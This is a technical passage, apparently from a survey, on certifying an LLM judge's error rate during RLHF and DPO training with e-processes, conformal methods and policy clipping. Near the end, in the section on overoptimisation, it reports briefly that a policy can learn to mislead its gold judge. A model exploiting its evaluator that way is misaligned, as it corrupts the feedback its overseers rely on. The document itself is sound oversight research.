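Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that the accepted error rate is at most 10% in all of ten rounds. The simplest approach is to divide the allowed failure probability of 0.05 equally, giving each round 0.005. The chance that any of the ten checks wrongly passes a threshold is then at most 0.05, however the rounds depend on each other. If the number of rounds isn't fixed in advance, the developer can allow round $j$ a failure probability of $6\delta/(\pi^2 j^2)$. These probabilities add up to the total allowance $\delta$ over infinitely many rounds, but later rounds need more human labels because their share is smaller.

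Suppose the judge's true error rate on accepted pairs is 5% in every round. With 300 accepted pairs, the exact binomial bound is at most 10% if the judge makes no more than 16 errors. It makes 15 on average, so it passes about two-thirds of the time.

| Accepted pairs labelled per round | Errors allowed | Chance of passing one round | Chance of passing all ten | Labels over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
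| 300 | 16 | 67% | 2% | 3,000 |
| 500 | 33 | 95% | 63% | 5,000 |
| 700 | 49 | 99% | 92% | 7,000 |

Certification therefore becomes possible at roughly 300 pairs per round, and a developer who wants the run to go smoothly needs about twice as many. A failed check does not stop training, since the developer can use a stricter threshold for that round or send more pairs to people. Covering ten rounds instead of one takes fairly few extra pairs per round. For a single round at 95% confidence, the judge could make up to 21 errors on 300 pairs and still pass, and it would pass 95% of the time. Covering ten rounds raises the number of pairs needed for that pass rate from 300 to 500 per round.

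These counts include only accepted pairs because a developer can run the judge before collecting human labels and skip every pair it would reject at the loosest threshold under consideration. *Trust or Escalate* searches from strict to loose thresholds with fixed-sequence testing, and this method does not require dividing the 0.005 further among the thresholds. However, the first threshold must accept at least 51 pairs, the minimum at this confidence even if the judge agrees with the human label on every one.

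### Testing while the labels arrive

A developer whose judge made 17 errors on 300 pairs may want to label another hundred and test again. The binomial bound is not valid for repeated tests like this, because each test is another chance to pass by luck. The developer can instead use an *e-process*, a running score of evidence whose error guarantee holds no matter when the developer checks it.

For the judge above, the score starts at 1. Each correct accepted label multiplies it by $0.95/0.90 \approx 1.056$, and each wrong one multiplies it by $0.05/0.10 = 0.5$. If the true error rate is exactly 10%, the average factor is $0.9 \times 1.056 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 1$, and at any higher error rate it is below 1. So when the error rate is 10% or more, the score is like a gambler's wealth in a fair or unfavorable game. By *Ville's inequality*, the probability that such a score ever reaches $1/\delta$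 is at most $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.005$, the developer can certify the threshold as soon as the score reaches 200.

At a true error rate of 5%, this takes about 320 accepted pairs on average. If the judge is right on the first 98 pairs, those are enough, and if it makes more errors than expected early on, labeling can continue. At a true error rate of 8%, even the best choice of factors would need about 2,200 pairs. The number of labels needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true error rate and the target, so improving the judge saves far more human labeling than improving the test. A run with 100 rounds would need a score of 2,000 in each round. At a 5% error rate, that takes about 460 accepted pairs per round, or 46,000 in total.

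### Controlling a long-run average

The schedule above needs pauses. *Adaptive conformal inference*, from Gibbs and Candès (2021) in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, works on a stream that changes all the time. Like the weighted method in the previous section, it gives each pair a set of possible labels, and it adjusts the error level $\alpha_t$ behind that set after every human label:

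$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the human label and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a step size. With a target of 10% and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which makes the next set more cautious, and a hit raises it by 0.001. $\alpha_t$ can remain stable only if there are nine hits for every miss.

Over $T$ labels, the average miss rate differs from the target by at most $(\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma)/(\gamma T)$. With these settings, that is 9 percentage points after 1,000 labels and 0.9 points after 10,000. The bound holds without any assumption about the data, even if an adversary chooses the answers.

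The average does not limit the error rate in any particular round. For example, error rates of 4% in the first five rounds and 16% in the last five average 10%. By the time the method reacts, the policy has already trained on the wrong labels, and extra caution later does not remove them. The average also applies to label sets, so, like the coverage guarantee in the previous section, it does not limit the accepted error rate.

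*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) compares adaptive conformal inference with other methods on five models that were still training. Adaptive conformal inference accepted 78% to nearly 100% of answers. On four of the five tasks, the error rate among accepted answers ended 0.6 to 4 points above the target.

### Conformal Selective Acting

Khosravi and Huo's method applies e-processes to a policy that keeps training after deployment, such as a model used by a hospital or law firm. A program checks each answer, for instance against dosage rules, but before seeing the result, the system must decide whether to release the answer. Releasing an answer corresponds to accepting a judge's label.

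The method keeps one score for each of 15 candidate thresholds. At threshold $q$, item $t$ contributes

$$X_t(q) = A_t(q)\,(E_t - \alpha)$$

where $A_t(q)$ is 1 if the threshold accepts the item and $E_t$ is 1 if the answer is wrong. This is the loss that SCOPE uses. The score is the product of the factors $1 - \lambda_t X_t(q)$, where $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet. The method sets each bet from earlier results, so it does not have to know the true error rate in advance. At a 10% target, the largest bet it allows gives exactly the factors 1.056 and 0.5 from the example above.

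A threshold is certified once its score reaches a limit that accounts for testing 15 thresholds at once. The system abstains on everything until a threshold is certified, then uses the loosest certified one.

The evidence scores require only that the policy and the confidence score for an item be fixed before its result arrives. Ordinary training meets this condition if updates happen between items. Choosing the loosest certified threshold also requires that looser thresholds never have lower error rates. The third assumption, that a safe threshold stays safe, is the hard one for preference training. A high evidence score proves that the error rate was below the target at some time while the evidence built up, but not that it is below the target now. The basic version of the method never withdraws a certificate.

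Khosravi and Huo handle deterioration with a drift term. With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, for all $T$ at once,

$$R_T \le \alpha + \bar\nu_T + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_T}}\right)$$

up to a very slowly growing factor. Here $R_T$ is the error rate among all $N_T$ answers released so far, and $\bar\nu_T$ is the average amount by which the error rate of a certified threshold may have risen above the target. The user has to declare a limit on that rise. In the live experiments it was zero. A developer who could justify such a limit for a policy that trains against its judge would already know most of what the new labels are meant to reveal.

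$R_T$ is also cumulative. After 5,000 accepted labels with an error rate of 5%, the next 1,000 could have an error rate of 35% before the overall rate reached 10%. To certify the current round, the developer has to reset all scores to 1 when the round begins. Khosravi and Huo offer this as a variant for unstable settings and estimate that each reset takes 100 to 400 items. If the policy is frozen between resets, this variant becomes the plain schedule with an e-process in place of the binomial bound.

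### The live training runs

The experiments cover five combinations of model and task, with 10,300 newly generated items. The model answered questions in batches of 100, writing five or eight answers to each question. Its confidence was the share of answers that matched the most common one. A program checked whether the most common answer was correct. The model then trained briefly on its correct answers before the next batch.

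| Task | Target error rate | Error rate if all answers accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 40% | 51.2% | 53.3% | 32.2% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 25% | 28.7% | 52.0% | 19.8% |
| HEAD-QA (health exams) | 30% | 28.5% | 90.9% | 27.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 15% | 19.0% | 64.7% | 10.1% |
| CaseHOLD (law) | 35% | 38.3% | 59.7% | 28.5% |

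Khosravi and Huo report no violations of the bound in 100 replays, 20 per task. Methods that set one threshold in advance had almost none, but the best of them accepted far fewer answers than Khosravi and Huo's method on most tasks.

This is weaker evidence for preference training than it looks. The replays shuffle the recorded items, which mixes answers from early and late policies, so they never test a method on a steady decline. Accuracy changed little in any case. On MATH, it went from 47% to 52% over the eight batches, with no clear trend. The training loop also ignored the system's decisions to accept or abstain, whereas in online DPO those decisions determine what the policy learns. The standard for "no violation" on MATH is also generous, because it allows errors up to the target plus a statistical allowance. One replay counted as having no violation even though its running error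 rate peaked at 57.7%, against a target of 40%.

A separate test with 16 artificially ordered streams is closer to the problem, because some put easy questions first and hard ones later. The method did not violate the bound in any of 160 runs, partly because it abstained on every question in 9 of the 16 settings. Methods with a threshold fixed in advance failed on several streams, and one that never adapts reached an error rate of 31.8%.

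### When people label only a sample

In these experiments a program checked every item, including those on which the system abstained. People cannot check 10,000 pairs a round, so Khosravi and Huo extend the method to random checks. If each item is checked with probability $\pi$, a checked item contributes $X_t(q)/\pi$ and an unchecked one contributes nothing. To keep the score from going negative, the bet has to be multiplied by $\pi$.

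When $\pi$ is constant, the two changes cancel. A labelled pair moves the score exactly as much as it would if people labelled everything, and an unlabelled pair leaves it unchanged. The number of human labels needed therefore stays the same, but collecting them takes longer. The judge in the running example still needs about 320 labelled pairs, but if people label one accepted pair in ten, that requires about 3,200 accepted pairs. With a 50% acceptance rate, this takes about 6,400 of the round's 10,000 pairs.

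The experiments match this arithmetic. On a set of mathematics problems with a target error rate of 40%, the first certificate came after an average of 70 items when the program checked every item and 705 when it checked a tenth of them. The final error rate stayed below the target at every sampling rate, but the running error rate crossed its limit more often as the program checked fewer items, rising from 1 in 20 replays to 6 in 20.

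A deployed system has to wait for pairs to label because users send one question at a time. In a training run, the developer can generate the whole batch from the frozen policy and send the first few hundred accepted pairs to people before the judge labels any for training. Spreading the same number of human labels through the round only makes sense if the policy has to keep updating, and then the early labels are for an older policy's outputs.

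### Fixed schedules and triggers

A developer could save labels by recalibrating only when something seems wrong, but would still need human labels to detect the problem.

An e-process can provide the alarm if its test is reversed, so that its score grows when the error rate is above 10%. To detect a rise to 20%, each wrong label doubles the score and each correct one multiplies it by 0.89. The score then takes roughly 75 accepted pairs to reach 20, the level for 95% confidence. Detecting a rise to 12% would take more than 1,400. Triggers therefore need few labels to catch a judge that fails badly, but detecting a small breach of the target takes more labels than obtaining a new certificate. The absence of an alarm also doesn't certify the judge, since there may not have been enough data to trigger one.

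The alarm needs to be valid every time the data are checked. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested a common alternative, which reruns an ordinary 5% significance test on a rolling window whenever a new observation arrives. This method raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, compare recalibration schedules most directly. They used prompted judges to score chatbot conversations from an online shop from 1 to 5, and recalibrated a judge by rewriting its prompt. On the fixed schedule, they recalibrated after 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417 conversations. On the triggered schedule, they recalibrated when the judge's average error over the last 20 or 50 conversations passed a limit. The mix of good and bad conversations changed abruptly after conversation 214.

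With one method of rewriting the prompt, the average error over the whole stream was 0.59 points on the fixed schedule and between 0.49 and 0.54 with triggers. With another, it was 0.53 on the fixed schedule and between 0.47 and 0.56 with triggers. The most sensitive trigger had the lowest error with both methods, but it also recalibrated most often, so it is unclear whether better timing or more frequent recalibration reduced the error. The judge received a human score for every conversation immediately, so the triggers needed no extra labels. In preference training, collecting those scores would use up much of the labelling budget.

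Adapting the judge itself also carries a risk. Immediately after the change, some rewritten prompts did worse than the original, in one case by 12%, probably because they had become too specialised in the earlier conversations. All configurations recovered later, though most did not regain their earlier advantage. Resetting a threshold carries less of this risk because it doesn't change the judge's preferences. Rewriting the prompt also requires a new bound, because it produces a new judge.

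The fixed schedule is the sounder choice for a developer who wants a guarantee in every round. A trigger can also run between planned checks, such as during a long PPO round, to catch large failures early.

### A changed policy or a changed judge

When new labels show more errors than before, the judge may have changed rather than the policy. Many prompted judges run on a company's servers, and the company can update the model without notice. In that case the developer may be able to return to the old version, but if the policy has changed, the developer needs to reset the threshold.

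Li separates the two causes with *anchors*, a fixed set of human-labeled items that the current judge scores repeatedly. Since the items never change, the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels can change only if the judge does. One e-process tracks this gap, and another tracks the quality of the system's new answers. If the anchor alarm goes off before the quality alarm, or within a set window after it, Li's rule attributes the change to the judge. The window is necessary because a stricter judge makes the system look worse, which can set off the quality alarm first.

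Li tested this with 200 anchors, scoring one of them after every five new items. Li first switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is slightly more lenient. The anchors detected the switch in all 60 runs on a dataset of chatbot answers, typically after about 500 items, and in 50 of 60 runs on a dataset of summaries. In a second test, Li kept the same model but told it to grade more strictly. With a window of 300 items, the rule correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in every run on summaries, where the scores changed more. With only 50 anchors, scored a quarter as often, the rule mostly misattributed a simulated change in the judge to the system.

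The calibration pairs from round one can serve as anchors in preference training, and re-scoring them takes no human work. But anchors do not detect the main problem here, because their scores stay the same when the judge is unchanged and the policy learns to write answers that the judge scores wrongly. A clean result on old pairs is therefore not evidence of the judge's error rate on new ones. A developer who runs a fixed copy of an open-weight judge hardly needs anchors, since the judge does not change.

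### Choosing which pairs people label

So far, people have labelled a random sample. The same number of labels could be more informative if people concentrated on pairs whose outcome is uncertain. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) give every item a known probability of going to a person, and weight each label by the inverse of that probability to keep the estimate unbiased. The best probability is proportional to the standard deviation of the human label given everything known beforehand. Their method estimates this standard deviation from earlier labels and uses judges' outputs to fill in for items that people do not label. The resulting confidence interval remains valid whenever labelling stops.

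On Chatbot Arena, reaching an interval 10 points wide took about 870 human labels, compared with 1,100 for the best alternative, a saving of 21%. A simple calculation suggests a similar saving when estimating a judge's error rate. Suppose half of the accepted pairs have a 1% chance of error and half have a 9% chance. The standard deviations are 0.10 and 0.29, so people should label the riskier pairs nearly three times as often. This reduces the variance of the estimated error rate by about 19% compared with a random sample. The gain is useful, but the number of labels needed stays on the same scale, and the method requires knowing which pairs are risky.

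Every pair needs some minimum chance of being labeled by a person. Otherwise, the judge's confident mistakes, such as missing a small error in a friendly answer, would stay hidden. The method also assumes that all items come from one fixed distribution, so it should be used within a single round, while the policy is frozen.

Choosing which pairs the judge labels is riskier than choosing which pairs people label. In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider the case where developers select the comparisons from which a reward model should learn most. This selection changes the distribution of pairs, so judge errors that cancelled out in a random sample may all point the same way in the selected one. For example, a judge might overrate friendliness on some topics and underrate it on others, and the selection might favour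 the topics where it overrates friendliness. Du, Zhang and colleagues model the judge's bias alongside human preferences and pick pairs that help to distinguish the two. On Chatbot Arena, with 17 judges, this reduced the average loss of a simulated policy by 29.1% compared with a similar design that ignores the bias.

The same mechanism can invalidate an error bound even when the policy is frozen. If people label random pairs for calibration and the judge then labels the most informative pairs, the two sets are no longer exchangeable. The developer has to apply the selection rule first and then draw the calibration pairs from the selected pairs.

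### How often laboratories refresh their judges

Large developers have collected fresh labels during training for years, mainly to retrain the judge. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic updated their reward models and policies roughly once a week with new human comparisons. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe a similar routine at Meta in *Llama 2*. Annotators delivered comparisons in weekly batches over five versions of the chat model. Before each new version, Meta collected comparisons of answers from the previous one, because a reward model not trained on such answers quickly becomes less accurate.

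Meta gathered more than 1.4 million comparisons in this way. The 7,000 labels in the table above are about half a percent of that, so a laboratory collecting labels on this scale could certify every weekly round at little extra cost. It would have to keep the certification labels out of the reward model's training data. Even then, the guarantee would cover only the policy at the start of each reinforcement learning run.

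*Kimi K2*, the 2025 technical report from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, describes a faster way to update the judge without new human labels. The model acts as the judge by comparing its own answers to open-ended requests. During training, Moonshot keeps updating this judge with the current policy's answers to problems that a program can check. This keeps the judge up to date with the policy on mathematics and code. The updates can't show whether its judgement of tone or clarity also stays up to date, because no person labels those comparisons. None of the three reports gives a bound on how often the judge disagrees with people.

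## Keeping the bound by limiting how far the policy moves

Unlike most distribution shifts, the one in preference training comes from the developer, who can calculate how likely the new policy is to write any given answer before sampling from it. The developer can therefore limit how far the policy moves so that the existing human labels still support the error bound, instead of collecting new labels as the policy changes.

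If no answer pair becomes more than $W$ times as likely as it was under the first policy, the share of pairs that the judge accepts and gets wrong can grow by at most a factor of $W$. For example, if the judge accepts half of the pairs throughout and is initially wrong on 5% of those, a limit of $W = 2$ keeps its error rate on accepted pairs at or below 10%. Like the limit $\alpha + d/c$, this bound covers the worst possible change and remains valid with feedback from the calibration set.

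In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster and colleagues use the calibration labels to choose the limit, which can be much looser than one based on the worst case.

### Clipping a policy

The method starts with a safe old policy, whose risk is known to be acceptable, and a new policy that training has produced in any way. It builds a third policy between them:

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid x) = \frac{\min\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)\big)}{\psi(\beta)}$$

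Here $a$ is the output, $\psi(\beta)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\beta$ sets the limit. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO's loss. A very small $\beta$ gives the old policy, and a very large one gives the new policy.

Suppose there are only three kinds of answer pair and the judge accepts them all. It is wrong on 2% of pairs with a clear difference, 10% of pairs with a subtle one, and 30% of pairs where a friendly answer contains a factual slip.

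| Policy | Clear | Subtle | Friendly slip | Judge's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 30% | 10% | 7.2% |
| New | 20% | 40% | 40% | 16.4% |
| Clipped at $\beta = 2$ | 25% | 50% | 25% | 13.0% |
| Clipped at $\beta = 0.8$ | 38% | 46% | 15% | 10.0% |

With $\beta = 0.8$, the caps are 48%, 24% and 8%. The new policy is below the first cap and above the other two, so its first share stays at 20% and the others are cut to 24% and 8%. The three shares add up to 52%, and dividing each by 0.52 gives the last row. No kind of pair has become more than $0.8/0.52 = 1.54$ times as likely. In general, the limit $W$ is $\beta/\psi(\beta)$.

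The developer can get this policy by *rejection sampling*, without changing the new model's parameters. The developer draws pairs from the new policy and keeps each one with probability $\min(1, \beta\,\pi_{\text{old}}/\pi_{\text{new}})$. In the example, this keeps every clear pair, 60% of the subtle ones and 20% of those with a slip, or 52% overall.

Capping the weights of old labels, as in the section on reweighting, leaves a bias because the policy still produces the answers whose weights were cut. Limiting how far the policy moves keeps the true weights within the cap, so none have to be cut and this bias doesn't arise.

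### Choosing the limit from the calibration labels

Estimating the error rate at many values of $\beta$ and choosing the largest that looks safe favours estimates that are low by chance. If ten policies each have a true error rate of 12%, and their estimates are independent with a standard error of two percentage points, there is an 82% chance that at least one appears to meet a 10% target.

Prinster and colleagues instead try values of $\beta$ in increasing order, stop at the first failure and use the last value that passed. A value passes if

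$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i + w_{\max} B}{\sum_i w_i + w_{\max}} \le \alpha$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on calibration item $i$, $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $w_i$ is the item's probability under the clipped policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The next output does not exist yet, so the rule gives it the worst loss and the largest weight it could have, $w_{\max}$. If all the calibration data come from the old policy, $w_{\max}$ is at most $W$.

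Because of this worst-case term, the policy can't move far when the calibration set is small. The rule can be applied to a judge by setting the loss to 1 for an accepted wrong label, 0 for an accepted correct one and $\alpha$ for an abstention. This is Badshah and colleagues' loss with $\alpha$ added, as in the section on reweighting. With 500 calibration pairs and a 10% target, a judge that accepts half of the pairs and is wrong on 5% of those fails the rule once $W$ exceeds about 14, even if reweighting leaves both rates unchanged. A judge that starts with a 10% error rate on accepted pairs fails the rule before the policy moves.

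A limit of 14 is far better than the worst-case limit of 2, but with weights of up to 14, the effective sample size of the 500 labels can be as low as 36.

### What the theorem guarantees

The result for the clipped policy is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] \le \alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B - \alpha)\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ measures instability. It limits the average relative change in the chosen $\beta$ when one data point replaces another in the calibration set. For the judge's loss at a 10% target, the second term is $0.9\,\epsilon$. As with SCOPE, turning this into an accepted error rate means dividing the excess by the acceptance rate. If the judge accepts half of the pairs, an instability of 1% raises the bound from 10% to 11.8%, and one of 5% raises it to 19%. A developer can aim for a stricter target to absorb the extra term, but has to estimate the instability to know how much stricter.

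The instability term is needed because searching from safe to aggressive is not enough to keep the bound. Prinster and colleagues' method for thresholds, *generalised conformal risk control*, searches in this order, but they give an example with three data points in which its expected loss is 1.5 times the target. Its theorem therefore also requires the loss to change smoothly with the threshold, which SCOPE's loss does not do.

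Policy control avoids this problem. The judge and its threshold stay fixed, and only the policy depends on $\beta$. Doubling $\beta$ can at most double or halve the probability of any output, whatever the loss. The smoothness condition therefore holds even for a judge whose errors follow no pattern.

The theorem uses exact permutation weights and the largest weight over every possible next output, neither of which is practical to compute. The implementation instead treats all past data as draws from a single mixture of the past policies and takes the largest weight found in a sample of outputs. It also estimates $\psi(\beta)$ by sampling. The mixture is exact when all the calibration data come from one policy and have not influenced the new one. The sampled maximum can miss a rare output with a much larger weight, so for a single old policy, the cap $\beta/\psi(\beta)$ is a safer choice.

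The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, and a high-probability bound would suit a developer with one training run better. The developer can get one by thinning the calibration pairs, as described under reweighting, and trying the limits in a fixed order from small to large. With the same judge and 500 pairs, $W = 3$ leaves about 167 pairs, of which the judge accepts 83 and gets about four wrong. The upper bound at 90% confidence is then just under 10%. Requiring a high-probability bound therefore reduces the limit from about 14 to about 3.

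### A small language model trained with DPO

The experiment closest to preference training is in sequence design, where Prinster and colleagues used an artificial test that imitates protein engineering. Each sequence has 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32, and its score depends on how well it matches four hidden patterns. Some tokens are not allowed to follow certain others, and a sequence that breaks this rule is infeasible and worthless, like a protein that cells cannot produce.

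The safe policy was a language model with 14 million parameters, fine-tuned on improvements that a genetic algorithm had found. Twenty rounds of DPO then trained it to prefer sequences with higher scores. The experiment used DPO because earlier work had found that it often produces infeasible sequences. Without control, the share of infeasible sequences quickly passed 80%. With control, it stayed near the declared level, and the scores still improved.

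At targets above 60%, the controlled runs slightly outperformed the uncontrolled one, probably because they wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible sequences. This supports the idea that limiting the policy doesn't have to slow learning, but 60% is a loose target compared with the 10% a developer might want for a judge. A program also checked sequences in every round, so the calibration data kept growing. The experiment therefore doesn't show how far a policy could move using only its original labels.

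Control also worked in a test of active learning, in which a model chooses the data it learns from. On three datasets, the policy favoured records the model was uncertain about, which Prinster and colleagues had made likely to be infeasible. Clipping kept the infeasible share at the 20% target while prediction error fell, in some cases to a lower level than without control.

They tested the generalised method for thresholds on medical questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers, GPT-4o split them into claims, and the method removed claims below a confidence threshold. The loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. Averaged over 25 random splits, this share was at or below the target at every target level from 0.5% to 10%, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. Because this loss jumps in the same way as a judge's, the result is evidence that the search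 works in practice, but it doesn't show that the theorem applies.

### Controlling the pairs that a judge labels

No published experiment, including those by Prinster and colleagues, applies policy control to a preference judge. In such an application, the output $a$ would be a pair of answers, and the controlled policy would be the one that writes pairs for labelling. The developer would draw a pair, keep or reject it by comparing its probability under the two policies, and pass only the kept pairs to the judge. The trained model could move further than the clipped policy, because the bound covers only the labels that enter training.

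This is easy to apply to online DPO, where sampling and training are separate steps. PPO trains on answers its current policy has just generated, so the developer would have to filter those answers and correct the update for the filtering.

The judge must meet the target on the old policy's pairs, which requires human labels and a valid bound. The developer should set the threshold on one part of the labelled pairs, choose $\beta$ on another, and keep both parts out of training. Otherwise the new policy may already depend on the labels meant to test it. Reusing the same labels in later rounds brings back some of this dependence, because the earlier choice of $\beta$ affected what the policy learnt. Unlike the mixture, the exact permutation weights account for this dependence.

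As with reweighting, the probabilities must be those of whole answers under the sampling settings actually used, and the limit has to apply to pairs. If the developer moves on to a new prompt after each rejection, prompts on which the policy has changed most will appear less often. The developer can instead redraw a pair for the same prompt, which requires a separate $\psi(\beta)$ for each prompt, or treat the prompt and the pair as one item with a single constant and accept that the mix of prompts changes.

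### Why a KL penalty does not keep the bound

Developers already limit how far a policy moves, usually with a KL penalty, but the penalty's strength doesn't correspond to any particular error rate for the judge. To find a strength that keeps the judge's error rate below 10%, a developer would have to train at several settings and collect human labels for each resulting policy. A default setting can work badly. In the uncontrolled sequence-design run, most of the output became infeasible even though the run used DPO's usual regularization toward a reference model, with the constant at 0.1.

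A known limit on KL divergence does imply a guarantee. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, construct prediction sets that stay valid for every distribution within a chosen divergence of the calibration data. Their key step reduces the worst case to an event that either happens or does not. If the event had probability $p$, its new probability $q$ must satisfy

$$q \log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} \le \rho$$

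where $\rho$ is the limit on the divergence. For a judge, the event is an accepted wrong label. This is sharper than Pinsker's inequality. For a judge that accepts half of the pairs and starts with a 10% error rate, a move of 0.01 nats per answer can raise the rate to about 20%, not 30%, provided the acceptance rate stays the same.

The KL limit is still strict. If the judge's error rate starts at 5%, accepted wrong labels make up 2.5% of all pairs. Doubling that share, and shrinking everything else in proportion, takes a KL divergence of only 0.01 nats per pair. So a developer who relies on KL alone to keep the error rate below 10% has to stop at 0.005 nats per answer. A cap of $W = 2$ on the probability ratio gives the same guarantee but allows a divergence of up to $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats per pair. The cap can allow more because it limits each pair directly, whereas KL divergence is an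 average that changes little when rare errors multiply.

### Adding a safety margin for each update

Another approach tightens the requirement in proportion to the planned policy change instead of clipping the policy. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) does this for a car driving near a pedestrian. The car keeps a certain distance from the pedestrian's predicted path, but the pedestrian reacts to the car, so a new driving plan makes the old measurements unreliable.

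After driving with the current plan, they find the radius around the prediction that contained the pedestrian's path 90% of the time, with a small correction for sampling error. They then add a margin equal to a constant times the change in the plan. That change depends on the new radius, so they solve for both together. Suppose the current radius is 2 metres, the corrected measurement is 0.8 metres, and each metre of change in the radius can alter the pedestrian's path by half a metre. The next radius is 1.2 metres, because $0.8 + 0.5 \times (2 - 1.2) = 1.2$.

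In simulation, with 1,000 new runs after each update, the margin kept coverage at the 90% target. Without it, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early episodes. In a second study with quadcopters, every method avoided all collisions, even without the margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other aircraft, which had learnt to avoid collisions and so hardly reacted to changes in the plan.

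For the car, the constant comes from known limits on how strongly each party reacts. Nobody has such a constant for how changes in a language model's parameters affect a judge's errors. The limit $\alpha + d/c$ can be used instead, where the total variation distance $d$ is the size of the change and $1/c$ is the constant. If the judge accepts half of the pairs and new labels certify an error rate of 6%, the policy can move by a distance of 0.02 before the limit reaches 10%. A PPO run that reaches 50 nats after 6,000 steps, with the growth described earlier, would move that far in about 20 steps. The margin requires no rejected samples, but it allows very little training between checks.

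### Rejected samples and slower learning

When the new policy has moved far, clipping takes less computation if the developer draws pairs from the old policy and keeps those that the new policy favours. This always keeps one pair in $W$, so with $W = 14$, 10,000 training pairs take about 140,000 draws. Rejection sampling from the new policy would keep far fewer, because almost all of its pairs exceed the cap. With the same $W$ and a distance of 8 nats per answer, roughly the estimate given earlier for a DPO run, it would keep about one pair in 10,000.

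The larger drawback is that those pairs are a selection from what the old policy already writes. Best-of-$n$ sampling makes an answer at most $n$ times as likely, and a pair at most $n^2$ times as likely. A limit of 14 per pair therefore allows about as much selection as picking the best of three or four answers. Raising the success rate on a problem from 1 in 16 to 1 in 2 makes pairs of correct solutions 64 times as likely, which exceeds the limit.

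The model can keep training on the clipped pairs, but they increasingly resemble data from an old policy. Lanchantin and colleagues' model did much better with fresh answers than with answers generated once at the start. Training on clipped pairs would probably give a result between those two.

To move the policy further, the developer can have people label pairs from the clipped policy and use that policy as the new reference. With a limit of 14 per stage, moving as far as that DPO run did would take at least seven stages, and so six new sets of 500 labeled pairs. Those 3,000 human labels are not far below the 5,000 or so needed in total to recalibrate the judge in each of ten rounds. The guarantee also holds only on average. Limiting how far the policy moves therefore saves human work mainly when a small improvement is enough or when the next batch of labels is late.

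## Do judges make more errors as the policy trains against them?

People would have to label new answers at many points in a training run to answer this question, so many experiments use a gold judge in their place. The design goes back to Gao and colleagues in 2022, who used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold judge. They had it label 100,000 answer pairs and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and had the gold judge score the policy's answers throughout.

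As the policy moved away from its starting point, the small judge's score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. Training past the peak is called *overoptimisation*. Later studies reproduced it with larger models and found that retraining the judge in each round reduces it. They also found that a policy can learn to mislead the gold judge. But none of these experiments measures the accepted error rate.

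### Where the gold score peaks

Let $K$ be the KL divergence from the starting policy and $u = \sqrt{K}$. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score, $G$, follows a simple curve for each way of optimising:

$$G_{\text{best-of-}n} = u\,(a - b\,u) \qquad\qquad G_{\text{RL}} = u\,(a - b \log u)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the judge and the method. With best-of-$n$ sampling, the gain peaks at $u = a/2b$ and falls to zero at twice that value, where the divergence is four times as large. With reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt and then tested it on up to 60,000.

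Larger judges had a smaller $b$, so the gold score fell more slowly. Policy size hardly mattered, since the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, judges of every size were barely better than chance.

More labels push the peak further out, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the policy as choosing among answers whose gold scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons and $p$ the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

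$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise this limit. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful divergence by at most 0.7 nats. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, though $\log M$ fitted almost equally well for the smallest judge. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy and did not train one, so the result may not carry over to a long PPO run.

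### Inflated scores and wrong labels

The gap between the two curves is *mean score inflation*, the amount by which the judge's average score for the policy's answers exceeds the gold judge's. An error bound applies to the judge's labels, which can stay correct even when its scores are inflated. Suppose the judge adds two points to any friendly answer. If training makes every answer friendly, the mean score is two points too high, but both answers in each pair get the same bonus, so it doesn't affect which one the judge prefers. The judge may even make fewer errors than before, when the bonus could lead it to prefer a friendly wrong answer to a plain right one.

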